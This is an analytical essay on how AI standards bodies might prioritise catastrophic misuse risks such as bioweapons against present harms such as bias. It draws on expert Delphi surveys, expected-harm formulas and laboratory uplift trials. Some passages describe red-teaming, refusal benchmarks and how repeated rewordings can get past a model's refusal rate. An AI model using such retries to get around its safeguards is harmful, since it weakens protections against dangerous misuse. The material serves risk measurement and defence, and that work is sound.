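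Kasirzadeh also argues that visible benefits now would build support for work on distant risks, while a narrow focus on extinction could persuade people that safeguards matter only in extreme cases. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that public concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. The team works for advocacy and campaign organisations and wanted to learn how to mobilise the public. They didn't measure whether a bias standard would increase trust in AI. A major attack could also damage trust, and Anthropic warns that one would probably provoke hasty and ineffective regulation.

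The last premise is that skills learned by dealing with ordinary harms will be useful for extreme ones. Kasirzadeh compares AI with aviation, where early inspections developed over decades into strict rules on airworthiness. She proposes a confidential database of AI near misses, like the one pilots use, and documentation for every model used in safety-critical or rights-critical settings. Staff who learned to investigate a faulty medical system could later investigate a more dangerous failure.

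Supporters of a narrow start can make the same argument in reverse. Anthropic says a testing system for today's models would provide infrastructure for future ones, and strong protection for a model's weights would help against many kinds of misuse. Record-keeping, incident reporting and independent auditing should be useful in either direction. Specialist skills are less likely to transfer, because someone who can compare rejection rates between groups of applicants still can't judge instructions for growing a virus. But starting with broader concerns would let many more organisations practise, since few people can work on classified weapons tests.

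Some writers reject the division between present harms and later catastrophes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms could make later catastrophes more likely or more severe. If so, reducing present harms has a further benefit that a simple ranking misses, though the paper doesn't estimate its size. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes judging each effort to prevent harm on its merits, whether it concerns bias, misinformation or a more speculative danger. A standards body that took this advice would compare particular projects, such as a test for hiring software and a test of whether an AI system can help with virology, and might alternate between the two kinds.

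### Objections to putting misuse first

Critics say that catastrophic misuse is too speculative to address first. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky accepted that the best models of 2024 probably could not yet help many more people carry out a catastrophic attack. But he replied that capabilities might improve quickly while safeguards take years to develop, so a standards body that waits for proof could start too late. Experiments with newer models give better evidence of how close that danger is now, but his argument for preparing early doesn't depend on what any one year's models can do.

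Neither severity nor certainty alone is enough to decide which risk to address first. Suppose a misuse catastrophe that would cost $100 billion has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, the same as if biased software costs ten million people $100 each per year. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, the biased software does ten times as much expected damage. But if the catastrophe would cost $13.8 trillion, the estimate for COVID-19, the same 0.1% chance gives an expected loss of $13.8 billion a year. Nobody knows the probability well enough to rule out either result, and a total in dollars leaves out lost rights and who bears the loss.

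Some misuse is also happening already. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a British House of Lords committee considered fears about human extinction exaggerated and wanted policymakers to deal with more immediate issues. The committee's near-term list still included security risks from misuse, such as cyberattacks, terrorist content and child sexual exploitation material.

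A more precise objection concerns marginal risk, the danger that the model itself adds. If a library book gives the same instructions as a chatbot, blocking the chatbot's answer achieves little. Companies accept this principle in their policies. In its early policy, which Karnofsky quotes, Anthropic measured the increase in risk against a baseline that included search engines and textbooks.

For a given kind of attack, the added harm is roughly *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *D*. Here *N* is the number of people who try, *p*₀ is their chance of success with existing tools, *p*₁ is their chance with the model as well, and *D* is the damage from one success. If 100 people try, and the model raises their chance from 1% to 3%, the expected number of successful attacks rises from one to three, an increase of two due to the model. This formula keeps *N* fixed, although easier methods might persuade more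 people to try.

The result depends heavily on when the evaluator sets the baseline. Suppose a second model raises the chance of success to 3.5%. That is 2.5 percentage points higher than with search engines and textbooks, but only half a point higher than with the first model. Each developer could show that its own model adds little, while the total danger grows with every release. The principle is still sound, but a standard that uses it needs to state the baseline and who may change it.

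The answer can also differ between models and over time. Ball thinks the benefits of the most capable open-weight models of 2025 probably outweighed their marginal risks, but says this could change with the next generation. A misuse standard can deal with that uncertainty by imposing strict duties only after a test finds a meaningful increase in risk. The objection then affects when the duties begin, but it isn't a reason to delay writing the test.

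Marginal risk also complicates the case for broader concerns. A hiring tool might reduce total discrimination by discriminating less than the managers it replaces. Yet a rejected applicant can still have a legal claim, because anti-discrimination law applies to how the employer treats different groups, even if earlier managers did worse. Comparing a system with existing practice makes sense when the aim is to reduce total harm, but less so when the law gives each person a right.

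Opponents of a narrow start also worry that it favours large firms. The companies that build the most capable models know the most about them, so regulators may come to depend on their advice. Ball acknowledges this danger and adds that any fixed threshold will catch smaller firms as powerful models become cheaper. Anthropic admits that accurate but difficult tests could favour companies with more resources.

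Both offer replies. Anthropic would apply a few tests to only the largest systems, which would exempt most small companies, and would pay for testers outside the industry. Ball argues that a central regulator with wide powers would attract pressure from many more groups. Lawyers or doctors, for example, could press for a rule requiring a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with their work. These replies address cost better than influence. Exempting small companies saves them money, but if only the largest companies help design the tests, those companies still have the most say over what counts as dangerous.

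### Objections to a broad start

Critics of broad standards mainly complain that they turn into box-ticking. Ball cites a Colorado law and the EU AI Act's assessments of effects on fundamental rights, which require paperwork before anyone has shown harm. He argues that such rules impose costs on firms throughout the economy without defining responsible use of AI. He would prefer regulators to develop objective, quantitative standards for the industries they oversee.

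Kasirzadeh expects nearly the opposite: less "compliance theatre" under a broader agenda, because firms would have to meet measurable standards instead of drafting speculative promises about preventing doomsday. Her earlier paper, *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (2024), gives reasons to doubt that catastrophic-risk policies are more exact just because they are shorter. In it, she examined the first version of Anthropic's policy, which defined a catastrophe as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model. She found no rigorous justification for those numbers and warned that a company could argue for a higher threshold to avoid strict rules. The definition also left out harm that several models cause together or that one model causes indirectly.

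The two writers reach different conclusions, but both want requirements that someone can measure. A vague clause encourages box-ticking, whether it concerns bias or catastrophic misuse. An auditor can check the results of a test that measures rejection rates or whether novices can complete a laboratory task. Covering more harms makes box-ticking more likely mainly because each harm needs its own test, and a committee that runs out of time may list a harm in the standard without including a test for it.

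Another objection is that a wide definition of AI safety mixes problems that have little in common. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, complains that it confuses threats to civilisation with arguments about who appears in AI-generated pictures. This is one of the least serious cases of bias, and a lost job or a wrongful arrest would be a fairer comparison. He is right that the problems need different experts and methods, but a standards body can assign them to separate groups.

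### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Critics of the focus on catastrophe often claim that it diverts attention from harms that AI is causing now. If they are right, putting misuse first would delay other standards and also weaken public demand for them.

The claim that talk of human extinction distracts people from present harms depends on several causal steps. In the version that *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers, such talk increases excitement about AI and investment in it, and this causes the distraction. The paper points out that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fears about extinction. Even if those fears did attract more investment, someone would still have to show that the money drew attention away from present harms.

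Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether news about extinction changes what people worry about. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with a total of 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential threats from AI. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

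Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table compares people who read about existential threats with the control group. The *P* value is adjusted because the three studies tested 69 hypotheses. A low value means chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference.

| What participants rated | Study | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted *P* value |
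|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | +0.28 on a 5-point scale | below 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | +0.25 on a 5-point scale | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | +0.18 on a 5-point scale | below 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | +0.12 on a 5-point scale | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | +0.36 on a 10-point scale | 0.37 |
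| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | +0.07 on a 10-point scale | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | −0.42 on a 10-point scale | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | +0.11 on a 10-point scale | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more likely to think that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

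One result does fit the crowding-out claim. In Study 2, people who read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance after adjustment. Study 3 did not repeat the result. Judging by its published figures, the true effect there was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely. However, the studies differed in that participants in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated all of them, and only Study 2 included Britons.

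The experiments also can't show what months of repeated coverage would do, since each participant read five short items during one survey. The existential-risk story that Hoes and Gilardi describe is mainly about AI systems escaping human control, and people might react differently to warnings about terrorists using a chatbot. The main results come from ratings, which let someone give both kinds of harm a high score, while a committee with enough experts for only one project has to choose between them.

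*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but notes that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Brian Chen focused on policymakers in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023), a response to a speech that Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, gave at the time of the Bletchley summit. Harris called for action on the "full spectrum" of AI risk, including threats to individuals and communities, but Chen argued that her speech still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI".

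The evidence about institutions is mixed. The British government planned the Bletchley summit around misuse and loss of control, but one of its four round tables on risk dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. President Biden's executive order the same week covered both misuse and civil rights. In July 2024 NIST published its misuse guideline on the same day as a broader document that included bias. Private funding for work on present harms also continued. In August 2023, after months of news about extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. But foundations can take a long time to decide on grants, and funding a campaign group doesn't add experts to a standards committee.

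A better test would compare the number of experts and the amount of money a standards body devoted to bias before and after it started working on misuse. It would also check whether the new work brought its own funding, because a bias project doesn't lose staff or money if a defence agency pays for extra people to study weapons. NIST's AI consortium would be an obvious case to study, but outsiders can't make the comparison without records of its earlier meetings.

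## Can expert rankings of AI risks settle the order?

A standards body that finds merit in both orders could ask specialists how large each risk is and start with the largest. In June 2026, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published a detailed survey of this kind, in which experts placed weapons and cyberattacks near the top. That ranking favours starting with misuse. But the researchers asked how much harm each risk might cause, and a committee with limited staff also needs to know how much of that harm a standard would prevent.

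### Expected harm and preventable harm

Risk managers often compare risks by expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. If a risk has several possible outcomes, they multiply each probability by the matching severity and add the results:

*H* = *p*₁*S*₁ + *p*₂*S*₂ + …

For example, if a risk has a 10% chance of killing 1,000 people and a 1% chance of killing 100,000, its expected harm is 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 deaths, most of which come from the less likely outcome.

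*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) explains that organisations following ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, should rank risks this way and divide their effort in proportion. ISO 31000 defines risk more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which Ziosi and colleagues note can include opportunities as well as losses. The severity of a risk therefore depends on whose objectives are considered. If a hiring tool is biased, a software company might count the cost of a lawsuit, while a public standards body would count the harm to rejected applicants.

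Dividing effort in proportion to expected harm can waste much of it, because some large risks are hard to reduce. A committee can compare possible standards by the harm each would prevent per unit of effort:

*V* = (*H*₀ − *H*₁) / *E*

Here *H*₀ is the expected harm without the standard, *H*₁ is the expected harm with it, and *E* is the effort, for instance in years of expert work. Suppose risk A causes 1,000 expected deaths a year and risk B causes 100. A standard for A would take ten expert-years and prevent 10 deaths a year, while one for B would take five expert-years and prevent 50. The committee would prevent one death a year for each expert-year spent on A and ten for each spent on B, so it should start with B even though A causes ten times as many expected deaths.

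*H*₀ also has to account for what other people would do without the standard. If developers already block dangerous answers, a standard that requires the same safeguards prevents little further harm.

### How the 2026 study worked

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers in the next round. This should remove disagreements that come only from misunderstandings and leave the real ones. The researchers ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts, who came from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds.

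The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons and environmental harm. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years, according to the *severity likelihood heatmap* from MIT FutureTech, the MIT group that worked on the study. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers left the details of those efforts open because they worried that a specific spending figure would bias the answers.

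The severity scale covered ten areas of harm, three of which appear below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Unequal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most noticeable bias |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
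| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Systemic oppression on a global scale |

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives each risk a single severity score by multiplying the number of each severity level by its probability and adding the results. In one example, probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% for levels 1 to 5 give a score of 2.55.

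That score differs from expected harm. Each level of financial loss is roughly a hundred times the one before, but the score rises by only one point. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm scores 3 and causes at most 99 casualties. A risk with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm also scores 3, but if the catastrophe took the form of deaths, the expected number would exceed 500,000. The chance of catastrophe is therefore a better guide for a committee that worries mainly about extreme events.

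### The risks at the top

The table lists the five risks with the highest severity scores. The intervals show the statistical uncertainty in the average estimate.

| Risk | Severity score | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
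| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "Power centralisation" means that AI concentrates wealth and control in a few hands.

The order within this group is weak evidence of which risks are more severe, because the five severity scores differ by only 0.05 and their intervals all overlap. A committee could reasonably conclude that weapons and cyberattacks are among the largest risks, but not that they are larger than power centralisation.

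The study also has no separate category for biological misuse. The category for weapons and cyberattacks includes malware, autonomous weapons and biological weapons, so it covers both a lone attacker using a chatbot and a government building armed drones. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or a system pursuing its own goals. Saeri and colleagues say an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon could plausibly fit either category.

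Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat such a chance as intolerable. That may be a good reason to act, but this threshold doesn't help a committee choose among the 18 risks.

The 18 figures also cannot be combined into a total, because the categories overlap and one event could count under several of them. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warn against this calculation because of the overlap.

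### Where bias and interpretability came

Discrimination and lack of transparency or interpretability both ranked outside the top five, so their severity scores can be no higher than 3.44. Under pragmatic mitigations, each has a 5% to 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, since only five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The other two risks above 10% were environmental harm, at 12%, and inequality and unemployment, at 11%. On these figures, the experts considered discrimination a smaller catastrophic risk than weapons but did not consider it negligible.

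The severity scale partly explains why bias ranked lower. In the column for unequal treatment, "systemic discrimination" counts as minor harm, the same level as a financial loss of less than $1 million. A biased hiring tool used across a country might score no higher than level 3 in that column. Experts could also count the deaths and financial losses that bias causes, but they seem to have differed in how they did so.

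One expert gave discrimination a 70% chance of causing substantial harm and a 30% chance of causing severe harm, citing biased tools in hiring, credit, insurance, health care and criminal justice. The resulting score is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3, only 0.19 below the average for weapons and cyberattacks, although this expert saw no chance of catastrophe. Another expected biased decisions to cost more than $2 billion a year and doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the cost below $20 billion. At $20 billion a year, the total would reach the financial threshold for a catastrophe in five years.

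One expert who rated unequal performance across groups asked what to compare the harm with. For example, some formulas for estimating kidney function make certain patients look healthier than they are, so these patients are less likely to receive transplants and more likely to die waiting. But the alternative to these formulas might be an expensive blood test that the patients' insurance doesn't cover. The survey didn't specify a baseline for such cases, so two experts could agree about the facts and still give different ratings.

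Lack of interpretability fits the survey even less well, because it does harm only through other failures. None of the ten areas of harm corresponds to it. One expert wrote that a lack of transparency had no meaningful effect on society in itself, and gave it a low rating for its part in other risks. Another thought that opaque medical systems could lead doctors to give the wrong treatment, because they can't check advice they don't understand. These experts may agree about what can go wrong and disagree only about which risk to count it under. Of the 272 experts, 163 claimed knowledge of this subject, more than for any other, so a shortage of specialists doesn't explain its ranking.

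### Ranking by reduction

The order changes if a committee ranks the risks by how far the chance of catastrophe falls between the two scenarios. The table compares four of the top five.

| Risk | Chance before and after mitigations | Fall in percentage points | Share of the chance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% to 12% | 9.5 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% to 12% | 9.0 | 43% |
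| Power centralisation | 18.0% to 11% | 7.0 | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% to 7% | 9.6 | 58% |

Of the four risks, competitive dynamics has the smallest initial chance but the largest reduction after mitigation. Its lead over dangerous capabilities in reduction is too small to matter, because the figures after mitigation are rounded to whole percentages. Power centralisation is third by initial chance and last by reduction. A committee would therefore put it ahead of competitive dynamics if it ranked the risks by initial chance, but behind if it ranked them by reduction.

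The fall still gives only the top half of the formula, because the researchers didn't ask about effort. A standards committee may also have little power to achieve it. Slowing a race between states could require a treaty, and breaking up concentrated wealth could require competition law. MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that model safeguards alone may not solve such problems. But developers can protect a model's weights or filter dangerous requests, and a standard can specify how. Saeri and colleagues argue that these measures could reduce several risks at once, which supports an early standard on misuse more directly than the severity ranking does.

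A standard on bias could still come first if it took much less effort to write. Suppose, for illustration, that mitigations would lower the chance of catastrophe from discrimination by 4 percentage points, compared with 9 for weapons and cyberattacks. If each standard could achieve the whole reduction, the one on bias would reduce catastrophic risk more per expert-year as long as it took less than four-ninths of the effort of the other. Drafters might manage that if they could build on discrimination law. The comparison also leaves out harms below the catastrophic level, and preventing those would probably be most of the benefit of a bias standard.

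The falls may not reliably measure how easily people could reduce each risk. A risk that starts higher has more room to fall, and Saeri and colleagues can't separate this effect from the experts' beliefs about which safeguards work. The experts may also have imagined different policies, since the survey described the policies in a single sentence. One participant noticed that answers tended to shift by about five percentage points between the scenarios and wondered whether people were choosing round numbers.

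### How reliable are the estimates?

All of these probabilities are personal judgements. Nobody can check them against a historical rate, because no AI catastrophe on this scale has happened. Research on forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme events much higher probabilities than superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The order of the risks would not change if every group of specialists exaggerated by the same proportion, but it might if weapons specialists exaggerated more than discrimination specialists.

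That possibility matters because different people rated different risks. The panel included 84 experts who claimed knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, 100 for discrimination and only 34 for environmental harm. If two risks both receive 12%, partly different groups rated them, and each group may be unusually worried about the subject it chose to study.

The panel was also unrepresentative in ways that could affect the order. About 79% of those who gave a region lived in Europe or North America, and only two lived in Africa. Men made up 68% of the panel. Among those who named an employer, 69% worked at universities or other research organisations, 5% in government and 4% at companies that build the most capable models. People could also nominate themselves, which may have attracted those with the strongest concerns. A standards committee might want to hear from more people who run hiring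 systems or have had an AI system reject them.

More seriously, the scale treats very different harms as equal. It counts either a $100 billion loss or a million deaths as catastrophic, which implies that each life is worth $100,000. One expert pointed out that the loss would reach that threshold if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, even if society as a whole were flourishing. Another wrote that financial scams using AI had already passed the catastrophic level of $20 billion a year, a figure that apparently comes from spreading $100 billion over the five years.

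On that reading, many small thefts can add up to a catastrophe, which probably helps explain why so many risks reached 10%. Someone who wants to put misuse first because a pandemic would be sudden and irreversible needs a narrower figure, such as the chance of a single attack that kills more than a million people.

### Severity, concern and other rankings

A second ranking in the study avoids the problem of separate panels, because all the experts saw the full list and chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation at 23.5% and disinformation and influence at 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared view of reality each received 21.6%. If every expert had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen about twice as often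 as that, but nearly three-quarters of the experts did not choose them.

Some risks ranked very differently for concern and for severity. Overreliance on AI came eighth for concern but twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may respond to whatever is most prominent outside their own field, or may care about things the severity scale doesn't measure. One expert's explanation fits the second possibility. They chose overreliance because it could gradually weaken human judgement and be hard to reverse, and deliberately left out risks that safeguards would probably reduce soon, such as privacy breaches. That may be a sensible way to choose what to worry about, but a standards committee might address privacy breaches first because it could do something about them.

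How the risks are grouped also affects this vote. Bias appears under both "unfair discrimination" and "unequal performance across groups", which could split its support, while weapons and cyberattacks share one category. If the survey had separated biological weapons from malware and merged the two bias categories, the same opinions might have produced a different order.

Forecasting tournaments offer an outside check on the size of the estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament forecasts of a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, far below their own panel's figures. But the definitions of catastrophe differ greatly. One tournament required more than roughly 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study required one million. The forecasts also cover AI as a whole, so they can't help a committee choose between bias and weapons.

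Surveys of the public suggest another order. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, for example, thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. This doesn't contradict the Delphi panel, because the participants were judging likelihood. The expert who gave discrimination no chance of catastrophe was also certain that it would cause at least substantial harm. Even with the same estimates, a committee will tend to begin with bias if it ranks risks by likelihood and with weapons if it ranks them by the chance of catastrophe.

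Saeri and colleagues propose a further Delphi study in which experts would judge how well particular safeguards work and how practical they are. The study would be most useful to a standards body if the experts considered specific standards documents, such as a test for biological misuse or a method for auditing hiring tools, and estimated how much harm each would prevent and how long it would take to write.

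## How well can biological misuse risk be measured?

A standard on biological misuse would need a test for whether an AI model makes an attack more likely. Evaluators can easily measure what a model knows about biology, but they have much less evidence about whether that knowledge would help someone cause harm. Nobody has yet established a score that separates safe models from dangerous ones.

### From knowledge to harm

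A model contributes to a biological attack only if several conditions hold. It must contain useful knowledge, and someone with bad intentions must be able to extract that knowledge, turn it into a workable plan, and carry out the physical work. The developer's safeguards, such as refusals and filters, must also fail to stop that person. A standard that tested only knowledge would give two equally knowledgeable models the same rating, even if one refused nearly every dangerous request and the other answered them all.

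The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends separately measuring how people find information, plan experiments, solve problems, carry out physical work and recover from failure. Separate results would help drafters choose a remedy. Developers can train a model to refuse requests for planning help, but if physical work is the main obstacle, controls on laboratories and materials may matter more.

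To estimate marginal risk, evaluators measure "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other resources they have. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) uses publicly available research and tools as the baseline. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word suggests an improvement, which trials don't always find.

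Uplift also depends on who is using the model, so a single figure for all users would hide differences in risk. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a lone attacker mainly gains information and help with problems but still lacks skill, while an organised group can pool its members' skills and equipment. Governments already have experts, so a model may improve their chances by a smaller proportion and still add more risk. Suppose a model doubles a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% and raises an expert team's chance from 30% to 36%. The team's chance grows by only a fifth, but its gain of six percentage points is sixty times the novice's.

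### What each kind of test can show

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Whether a model answers biology problems correctly | Whether a novice could ask the right questions or use the answers | Low, and easy to repeat on each new model |
| Expert red-teaming | Whether specialists can get dangerous help from a model | How much of that help they could have found elsewhere | High, because few people have the expertise |
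| Planning trial | Whether people write better plans with a model than without | Whether they could carry out the plans | High, because it needs many participants and expert graders |
| Laboratory trial | Whether people complete physical tasks more often with a model | Whether they could complete a whole project on their own | Very high, and it can take months |
| Refusal test | How often a model declines dangerous requests | Whether a determined user could get around the refusals | Low |

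Question sets are the quickest way to follow changes between models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that a 2024 model scored about 30% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions written by experts, and a 2026 model scored about 52%. When models did badly on such tests, evaluators could justify skipping the more expensive ones. A high score mainly means that evaluators need to investigate further. The paper concludes that no biological test is enough by itself to set a threshold, whereas in cybersecurity an exercise on a simulated network can be.

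Red-teaming can uncover dangers that nobody thought to write a question about. But as Kasirzadeh points out, its success depends on the testers' expertise and creativity, and finding no problems doesn't guarantee safety. Red teams also usually lack a comparison group, so an expert who gets a dangerous answer from a model may not know whether a search engine would have given the same one.

Controlled trials make that comparison by randomly assigning people to work with or without the model. *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), a Brazilian news report from Último Segundo, describes Anthropic's trials of both planning and laboratory work. The company's 2024 trial of basic laboratory procedures found no evidence that its model, Claude, improved performance. In a later trial, participants had up to two days to draft a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological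 weapons. People who used Claude 4 models without the usual safeguards scored higher than people with only the internet, and made fewer errors that expert graders considered important. The two trials tested different abilities and different models, so their results are compatible.

*BioTIER* (2026) is a refusal benchmark, which tests a model's safeguards. It describes uplift studies as "expensive, slow, and ethically constrained" and presents refusal tests as a complement to them. A refusal test also has to include harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's first open-weight model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones.

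An average refusal rate can make a model look safer than it is against a determined user. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten wordings of a request would have about a 69% chance of getting past Reflection AI's 88.9% refusal rate at least once (1 − 0.889¹⁰ ≈ 0.69). Real attempts aren't independent, and the 88.9% figure covers several kinds of harm besides biology. Even so, a standard should specify how many attempts testers make, because a model that usually refuses the first attempt could still fail within ten.

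### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of physical laboratory work. Earlier laboratory studies, such as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, 2025), were small or short. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

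The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 people had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use AI, but their only laboratory training was in safety. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

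The main measure, registered in advance, was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without AI (6.6%) completed the sequence, a difference that chance could easily produce. The group with AI had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Participants with AI also tended to get further before they stopped, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

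Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. It estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.42 times as likely. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there was a 95% probability that the true ratio lay between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. For the core sequence, the estimated ratio was slightly lower, at 1.32.

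### Why the trial can't settle the risk

The trial could easily have missed a serious effect because so few people completed the core sequence. The researchers had assumed that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, but only 6.6% succeeded without AI. They calculated that, at that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

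A more precise trial would be much more expensive. By a standard formula, it would need roughly 310 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, making it about four times the size of the existing trial. Judging by the attendance figures, the existing trial already used more than 22,000 hours of participants' time.

A wide interval matters more when each success could be a disaster. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attempts at some harmful act would succeed without AI. If the pooled estimate applied to that act, AI would raise the number to about 14, with an interval of 7 to 26. A committee might tolerate four extra successes if the act were petty fraud, but not if each one caused an epidemic.

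The estimate doesn't really apply to a whole attack, however. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and divided the work into separate tasks, so they didn't test whether a novice could obtain materials or combine the steps into one project. Those obstacles could make an attack much less likely than the task results suggest. A model might also help people overcome them, but this trial could not have detected such help.

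Hong and colleagues argue that the upper end of the interval probably rules out an average effect of more than about 2.6 times. This is useful evidence against claims that the chatbots of mid-2025 made ordinary novices far more capable at laboratory tasks. But they caution against treating their results as a "worst-case" estimate, and an attack may depend on an unusually able or persistent person.

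Other researchers have had the same difficulties. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. One warned that finding no uplift on one route to misuse doesn't rule out uplift on untested routes. Researchers also can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, whose motives differ. Participants nearly always know whether they have access to AI, and their expectations may affect how well they do.

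### What the trial says about later models

Models and users both change faster than researchers can run trials. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the laboratory trial, and participants with AI received access to both, so the trial measured the effect of access to a changing set of models. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, nearly six months after the last session. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers can rerun a question set on a new model, but they need new participants to repeat a trial.

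People disagreed about why AI had helped so little. One explanation was that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing laboratory work. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any single chatbot, which gives this explanation some support. If a lack of tacit knowledge were the main obstacle, better chatbots might not change much.

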